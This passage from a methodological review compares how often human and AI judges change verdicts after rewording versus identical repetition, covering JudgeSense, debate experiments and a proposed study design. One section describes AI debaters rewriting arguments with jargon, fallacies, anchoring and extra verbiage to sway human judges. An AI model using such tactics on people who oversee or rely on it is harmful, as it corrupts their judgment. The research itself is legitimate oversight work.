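Subtracting their 14 percent from the reversals in a framing experiment would be fair only if both studies used the same dilemmas and the same gap. Reversals ranged from 8 percent on the surgeon dilemma to 20 percent on a dilemma about diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one. If 20 percent of people reversed their verdicts under a new framing, that would be 12 points above the baseline on the surgeon dilemma but equal to the baseline on the gas dilemma.

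### The closest human comparisons for text

The hate-speech experiment by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran comes closer to a full comparison. Its annotators were slightly more consistent on translated texts than on unchanged ones. If we treat translation as a thorough rewording, the excess flip rate is 23.1 − 27.7 = −4.6 points.

A true excess can't be negative, so the negative result must come from chance or from differences between the two sets of texts. It gives no evidence that translation caused extra reversals, but it doesn't rule out an effect of wording. A 10-point shift in verdict probability would add only 1 point to the flip rate, and 22 annotators are too few to detect an increase that small.

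Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had ten people rate AI systems' answers under several paraphrases of the same instructions. At least three people rated each of 650 items, and their agreement across the paraphrases was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings. There is no matching figure for people who rated under unchanged instructions, so we can't tell whether the paraphrases lowered agreement. An earlier experiment that Subasic and colleagues cite does have such a baseline, and there paraphrasing annotators' guidelines reduced their agreement from 0.81 to 0.72. That baseline is agreement between different people, so we can use it to detect an effect of wording but not to tell how often one person would change her own label.

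### Reworded instructions for AI judges

Repeats are much cheaper with AI judges, because the experimenter needs neither fillers nor a gap of several weeks.

Bellibatlu and colleagues built their JudgeSense benchmark around this advantage. They collected 880 items that people had already labelled and gave them to 25 AI judges. Each item came with two versions of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge answered each version twice. The researchers compared each judge's agreement across the two versions with its agreement across identical repeats.

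The loss of agreement is the same as the excess flip rate. A loss of 0.057 means that rewording the instruction changed 5.7 more verdicts per 100 than repeating it did.

| Task | Average loss of agreement | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | 0.057 | Yes |
| Choose the better of two responses | 0.045 | Not established |
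| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 0.034 | Not established |

These averages cover only judges that were consistent enough on identical repeats. All four losses differ significantly from zero, but Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this is a weak result. Two instructions that affect a judge even slightly differently will produce some loss, so a large enough experiment will always detect it. They therefore asked whether each loss was clearly larger than 0.02, which they regard as the smallest that matters in practice. (They chose that figure after seeing the first judge's results.)

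The answer depends on how many of the judges are independent. Seven of the 25 models came from one company, and models from the same company share much of their training data and methods, so if one is sensitive to a phrase, the others may be too. Treating all 25 as independent would put all four tasks above the threshold. When the researchers grouped the models by company, the uncertainty grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and only coherence and factual correctness remained clearly above the threshold. Choosing the better of two responses, the task most like judging a debate, fell just short of it.

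The large loss on coherence comes partly from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to differ from its first answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That loss is still the largest of the four, but only about a third larger than the loss on factual correctness.

It also matters whether the paired instructions call for the same judgment. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, which the researchers withdrew, one instruction reversed the meaning of the two answers, so a judge that understood it correctly would have seemed to contradict itself. In the same version, the right answer always came first in the paired tasks, so a judge that always picked the first option looked both accurate and perfectly stable. The current version fixes both faults, but nobody independent has checked that its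 40 pairs of instructions are equivalent.

### Why a noisy judge looks less sensitive

Subtracting the share of ratings that change on identical repeats from the share that change after rewording can be misleading, as coherence ratings from two model judges show. Rewording the instruction changed 33 percent of the ratings from a small Llama model and 37 percent of those from a DeepSeek model. On identical repeats, the Llama model never changed a rating, while the DeepSeek model changed 37 percent. The difference, or loss of agreement, was therefore 0.332 for Llama and only 0.002 for DeepSeek.

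These results don't show that the DeepSeek model ignores wording. The interval around its loss is about ±0.06, and the model's own noise may hide real changes, as the slip model from the previous section predicts.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in two set-ups. They first queried it directly, then ran it through an agent harness, which is software that lets a model work as an agent. The harness sent the model 50 items at a time.

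| Factual correctness, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Direct query | Agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed after rewording | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Verdicts changed on identical repeat | 0% | 9.0% |
| Excess flip rate | 4.4 points | 1.0 point |

In the harness the model reversed itself more than twice as often after a rewording, but its measured sensitivity to wording fell by three-quarters.

The slip model corrects for noise by dividing by 1 − 2r, but here that doesn't recover the original figure of 4.4 percent from the direct queries. With a repeat flip rate of r = 0.09, the corrected estimate from the 1.0-point excess is that rewording changed 1.2 percent of true verdicts. Chance may explain much of the gap, since there were only 250 statements. The harness may also have added noise mainly on borderline statements. If those are also the statements on which wording matters, a correction that assumes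 equal noise everywhere will be too small.

Because of this problem, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results for a judge that agrees with itself on less than 90 percent of repeats in a given task. This excluded 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. The rule affects the results because it selects judges by self-agreement, which is one of the two numbers in the subtraction. Without it, the average loss would be 0.158 instead of 0.181 on coherence, and 0.039 instead of 0.034 on relevance.

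### Verdicts that change under identical input

Developers often try to remove noise from an AI judge by fixing the model version and setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, so at zero it should in principle give the same answer every time.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four judge models from Google and Anthropic, all running on Google's cloud service. Each judge compared the same pairs of chatbot answers ten times under identical conditions. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, the flip rate between runs ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to as much as 9.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects that the flips come from how cloud services batch requests and split calculations across machines, but did not test this.

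The changes were concentrated in a few close comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, had an overall flip rate of 4.9 percent on Arena-Hard, but a rate of about 40 percent on the comparisons where it changed its verdict at least once in ten runs. Roughly one comparison in eight therefore produced all the flips, so the two arms of an experiment need equally close comparisons.

Ayyagari also checked whether the order of the two answers affected the results. In a pilot with one pair of chatbots, a judge's repeat flip rate was 2.86 percent with the answers in one order and 2.89 percent with them reversed, and the same chatbot won overall either way. The chatbots differed clearly in quality, so order might matter more in a closer contest.

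Averaging removed most of the noise for some judges but not for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same chatbots at the top in all ten runs. For the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five chatbots differed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Raising a model's temperature, and so the randomness of its output, can lower agreement between its verdicts about as much as rewording the instructions. Subasic and colleagues ran five AI models at a temperature very close to zero. Across five identical runs, each model's verdicts agreed with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered the average to 0.40 in the main results table, though the text also gives 0.24. Keeping the instructions identical but raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered kappa to 0.39. The rewording and repetition arms must therefore also use the same temperature.

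### What carries over to human judges

The method works for people too. An experimenter should decide in advance how much more verdicts must vary after rewording than after plain repetition for the difference to matter. The experimenter may also need to group judges who share training or working conditions, just as one might group models from one company.

A model's repeat flip rate can't serve as an estimate of a person's. Even a single model's rate can go from zero to 9 percent when the software around it changes, and human rates are usually much higher. The 90 percent rule of Bellibatlu and colleagues would exclude almost all of the human studies described earlier, including every one in which people labelled text.

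Human noise also greatly increases the number of verdicts an experiment needs. Suppose a rewording truly changes 6 percent of verdicts, and slips are equally likely on every item. The median judge in JudgeSense changed only 1 percent of its verdicts on factual correctness when it saw an identical prompt. At that rate, an experimenter needs about 170 pairs of verdicts in each arm to detect, with 80 percent power, that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does. If people reverse 25 percent of their verdicts on identical repeats, slips halve the difference between the arms to 3 percentage points, and the experimenter needs about 3,400 pairs in each arm.

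JudgeSense also tests a different kind of rewording, in which Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the instruction to the judge but not the item being judged. In a debate, this would mean changing "pick the side that is right" to "choose the correct side." Both debaters face the same new instruction, so neither has an obvious advantage. Rewording side B's argument from "Expedited service takes only two weeks" to "For a fee, the passport office will finish in fourteen days" changes only that side's case, and may help or hurt it in particular.

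Among the earlier studies that reworded items, PluriHarms did not repeat any item word for word. Yang and colleagues used descriptions of patients, and no opponent argued the other side to the judge.

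## What experiments with human debate judges show

In the five main experiments with human debate judges, published between 2023 and 2026, nobody judged the identical debate twice with only time in between, so we can't get a repeat flip rate from any of them. They do show how often arguments change people's minds, and the most recent one measures the average effect of persuasive wording.

### One verdict per story

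Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Nineteen people, most of them from a university debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judges picked the right answer in 84 percent of the debates between people. Each person could judge only one question about each story, so that nothing learned in one debate could affect their verdict in another. This rule makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it also means that no one judged the same question twice.

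The judges stated a probability for each answer after every round, recording how their views changed. But they read new arguments in each round, and their own questions shaped those arguments. A debate like this can't be repeated exactly, because the judge might ask something different the second time. An experimenter could only have the judge reread the finished transcript, which is a different task.

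Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection, with AI systems as the debaters. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy. Each story could appear only once in the human experiments, so here too nobody gave a second verdict on the same debate. (The AI judges in the study did judge each debate twice, but with the debaters in the opposite order the second time.)

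The human judges were also an unusual group. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 and kept 21 after a test phase. They chose judges partly for agreement with one another and partly for the quality of their explanations, to avoid selecting for accuracy. A judge who is evenly torn agrees with any other judge only half the time, so selecting for agreement tends to remove noisy judges, along with consistent ones who see things differently. Unselected people would probably disagree more with each other and with their own earlier verdicts.

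High accuracy limits how noisy verdicts can be. If judges are right 88 percent of the time and their readings are independent, their repeat flip rate can be at most 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21 percent, and it is that high only if every judge has the same 88 percent chance of being right on every debate. At 84 percent accuracy, the maximum is 27 percent. The true rates could be far lower, because judges who always miss the same hard questions never reverse themselves.

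### Verdicts before and after a debate

Two later experiments took two verdicts from each person on the same question, but with a debate in between.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked human judges whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The judges then questioned two AI debaters over three rounds and answered again. Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2 percent before the debate to 70.1 percent after it. Judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 changed their answer in 24 percent of debates, and skeptical judges in 28 percent.

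In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used pairs of statements about technologies that few people know well, such as lab-grown embryo models. In the basic version, 92 people each read one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, and 25 percent changed their answer.

Neither experiment had a group that answered twice without hearing any arguments, so we don't know how many of these people would have changed their answer anyway. The direction of the changes is still informative.

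| Judges | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges (232 debates) | 36 | 20 |
| Carro and colleagues (92 people) | 19 | 4 |

If each judge's chance of giving each verdict had stayed the same, about as many judges would have moved toward the right answer as away from it. Noise alone is very unlikely to produce a split of 19 toward and 4 away, so something between the two verdicts improved their answers. It was probably the debate, although a few more minutes of thought might also have helped.

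A persuasive debate, like a rewording, prevents some of the changes that noise would have caused, so the four changes in the wrong direction do not show that these judges had little noise.

Both papers contain hints about how often judges change their minds for no good reason. Rahman and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In 225 sessions it argued for the answer the judge had already given, yet in 31 of them (14 percent) the judge switched to the other answer. Those switches could be ordinary noise, but some could be reasonable, since a judge who hears a weak case for her own view may start to doubt it. In that case, 14 percent would be too high an estimate of the noise. It could also be too low, because a consultant who supports the judge's answer should prevent some changes.

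Carro and colleagues had some people give a third verdict after discussing the debate. Of the 127 who talked with other people, 10 percent changed the verdict they had given just after reading the debate, as did 14 percent of the 105 who discussed it with two AI systems. New arguments would raise these figures above the rate at which people change their verdicts when simply asked again, while a fresh memory of the last verdict would lower them.

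If judges change about 10 or 14 percent of their answers when simply asked again in the same sitting, then perhaps half of the changes after a debate would have happened without it. This is a guess, but an experimenter could easily have checked it by asking some judges for a second answer after they had read an unrelated debate of the same length.

### Four ways to sway a judge

The most direct test of wording is by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They built 68 debates from four detective stories with known culprits. In one story, a high-school quarterback vanishes before a big game. One AI debater accuses his mother and the other accuses the boy of staging it himself. (The mother did it, because she thought football was dangerous.)

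Every debate has six turns, in which each side presents favorable facts, argues its case, and then rebuts the other side. For each story, Liu and colleagues generated one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, in which an AI system rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a particular weakness in human judgment. The 16 came from four interventions, each applied in two versions to each side, so the manipulated side was right as often as it was wrong.

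Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online, who each read one debate and gave one verdict. They excluded 29 people who read implausibly fast and 2 who didn't know what the story was about. Of the remaining 369 people, 72 had read an ordinary debate and 297 a manipulated one.

On average, the interventions shifted verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

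| Intervention | What the manipulated side does | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds a second reason with more facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one fact from the opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy | Uses flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

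No single intervention had a statistically significant effect, which is unsurprising given how few judges each one had. Side A won 66.9 percent of verdicts when its own argument was manipulated and 49.7 percent when side B's was. The shift of 8.6 points is half of that 17.2-point gap. Detecting a 17.2-point gap with 80 percent power takes about 125 judges per group, and each intervention had only 36 to 40. The data therefore can't show which interventions work, or whether some work better than others.

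The largest estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the verbose arguments contained an extra reason and extra facts from the story. A judge who found them more convincing may have been responding to better evidence.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than the interventions, but its effect can't be separated from differences between the stories. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates the gap was wider, at 75 against 32 percent. However, Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each story. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and a diamond necklace, and second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy. The same gap would appear if the first two mysteries were easier. Having hundreds of judges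 doesn't solve this problem, because there are still only four stories. Having half the judges of each story read the debate with the sides in the opposite order would separate the two explanations.

Liu and colleagues also asked people afterwards whether they had noticed biased arguing. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55 percent said yes, but so did 49 percent of those who read an ordinary one. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48 against 63 percent). Spotting the manipulation may have made them less likely to be swayed by it, but they answered this question after giving their verdict, and people may be more likely to see bias in the side they have just rejected.

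### An average shift without individual flips

Ordinary noise doesn't bias the 8.6-point shift, even though nobody gave a second verdict. Liu and colleagues assigned debates by a fixed schedule, in the order people passed a comprehension check. This should work much like random assignment, because people couldn't choose their debate and had no obvious reason to lean differently from those who arrived just before or after them.

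A torn judge who would pick side A on six readings out of ten gives only one verdict, which may go either way. Every group includes torn judges, so this randomness doesn't systematically favor one version of the debate. It only makes the result less precise, and the interval from 2.9 to 14.2 already accounts for that. The interval would be just as wide if every judge were perfectly consistent but the judges disagreed with one another. It doesn't account for the choice of stories, and four other mysteries might have given a different average.

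Like framing experiments with separate groups, the same design can't show how many individuals would have changed their verdict. If the same people had read both versions, anywhere from 17 to 83 percent could have changed their verdict.

Suppose an intervention raises every judge's chance of picking the manipulated side by 8.6 points. The excess flip rate is then 0.086², or about 0.7 percentage points. If 25 percent of judges reverse themselves when they reread the same text, 25.7 percent will do so when they read the manipulated one. Suppose instead that the intervention completely reverses 8.6 percent of judges, all of them firm, and does not affect the rest. The average shift is the same, but the excess flip rate is 8.6 points. Liu and colleagues' data fit both cases equally well.

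### The same text again, or fresh text

To explain a result like this, an experimenter needs a fresh-text baseline as well as the repeat arm. For this baseline, the AI system writes the side's argument again from the same facts but without the intervention. Unlike showing the same text again, this separates the effect of the intervention from the effect of replacing one text with another.

Liu and colleagues had neither. Their ordinary debates were a common starting point, and the AI system generated each manipulated argument anew. Two arguments written from the same plan can differ in clarity or emphasis by chance.

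Their screening makes this more important. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate, and Liu and colleagues kept it only if at least one model switched toward the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated the argument again. A plain rewrite could also pass. If noise alone gave each model a 10 percent chance of switching toward the rewritten side and a 5 percent chance of switching away, 36 percent of plain rewrites would pass on the first attempt. The human judges took no part in the screening, so it didn't inflate the measured effect of these particular texts. But it selected persuasive texts, and the jargon or fallacies may not be what made them persuasive. A fair control would have to put plain rewrites through the same screening.

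The ordinary debates, in which side A won 70.8 percent of verdicts, give some reason to want this control. Manipulating side B's argument cut side A's share to 49.7 percent, as expected, but manipulating side A's own argument also left it slightly lower, at 66.9 percent. If the interventions helped both sides equally, side A's share in the ordinary debates should have been about midway between those two figures, near 58 percent. With only 72 people in the ordinary-debate group, chance alone would produce a discrepancy this large about 4 percent of the time. Alternatively, side A's original arguments may have been unusually good, so that any replacement would have lost it votes.

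### A worked design

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether jargon sways debate judges. She prepares 20 short debates like those of Liu and colleagues and picks one side of each as the target, so that the target speaks first in half of the debates. She then makes three versions of the target's argument: the original, a version with jargon, and a new version without jargon. She screens the two new versions in the same way.

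For the directional test, she recruits 1,200 people who have seen none of the debates. Each reads one version of one debate and gives one verdict. Each version gets 400 judges, enough to detect a shift of about 10 points. Half the judges of each version see the two sides in the opposite order. She counts verdicts for the target side. At the 15 minutes per judge that Liu and colleagues allowed, the test takes 300 judge-hours.

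She uses new people here because their verdicts can't depend on an earlier reading. Judges who come back for a second session may also be more careful than those who don't.

**The repeat test.** A separate group attends two sessions exactly two weeks apart. Each judge reads four of the 20 debates in both sessions, one in each of these arrangements:

| First session | Second session | What a changed verdict counts toward |
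|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Repeat flip rate |
| Jargon | Jargon | Repeat flip rate |
| Original | Jargon | Reworded flip rate |
| Jargon | Original | Reworded flip rate |

Each session also includes six new filler debates, and the second session opens with three of them so that the judge doesn't start with a familiar debate. At the end, she says which debates she recognized. Liu and colleagues' debates were roughly 600 to 800 words long, so five minutes each should be enough. With ten minutes of instructions, a session lasts an hour.

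If 375 people start and one in five drops out, 300 will finish. They provide 600 pairs of verdicts on identical text and 600 on reworded text, which takes 675 judge-hours. If 25 percent of verdicts flip on identical text, the experiment can detect a flip rate about 7 points higher on reworded text. It would miss the 0.7-point increase that a uniform shift of 8.6 produces, but it could show whether jargon completely reverses the verdicts of a sizable minority of judges.

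Fifty of the 300 judges return for two more sessions, again two weeks apart, which adds 100 judge-hours. Each of them sees two debates in the same wording every time, so the experimenter now has four verdicts per judge on each of those debates, or 100 sets of four. These sets show whether the noise is spread evenly across judges. If every judge gives her preferred verdict about 85 percent of the time, about 9 percent of the sets will split two against two. If half the judges always repeat their verdict and the other half choose at random with even odds, about 19 percent will, although the repeat flip rate is about 25 percent in both cases. The experimenter can also check for drift by seeing whether the first and fourth verdicts differ more often than consecutive ones.

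| Part | People | Judge-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Directional test | 1,200 | 300 |
| Repeat test, first session | 375 | 375 |
| Repeat test, second session | 300 of the 375 | 300 |
| Extra repeats | 50 of the 300 | 100 |
| Total | 1,575 | 1,075 |

At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, judges' time would cost about $19,000. Rahman and colleagues paid a further third in recruitment platform fees for their screening survey. Fees at that rate would bring the total to about $26,000.

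Suppose the target side wins 58 percent of verdicts with the original text, 60 percent with the fresh text and 68 percent with jargon. Suppose also that judges change 25 percent of their verdicts on identical text and 26 percent on reworded text. Jargon accounts for about 8 of the 10 points that the target gained, with an interval from 1 to 15, and rewriting accounts for the other 2. Repetition alone would produce nearly all of the reversals. The 1-point excess has a margin of about 5 points either way, so under the slip model, jargon could still have reversed the settled verdicts of as many as one judge in eight.
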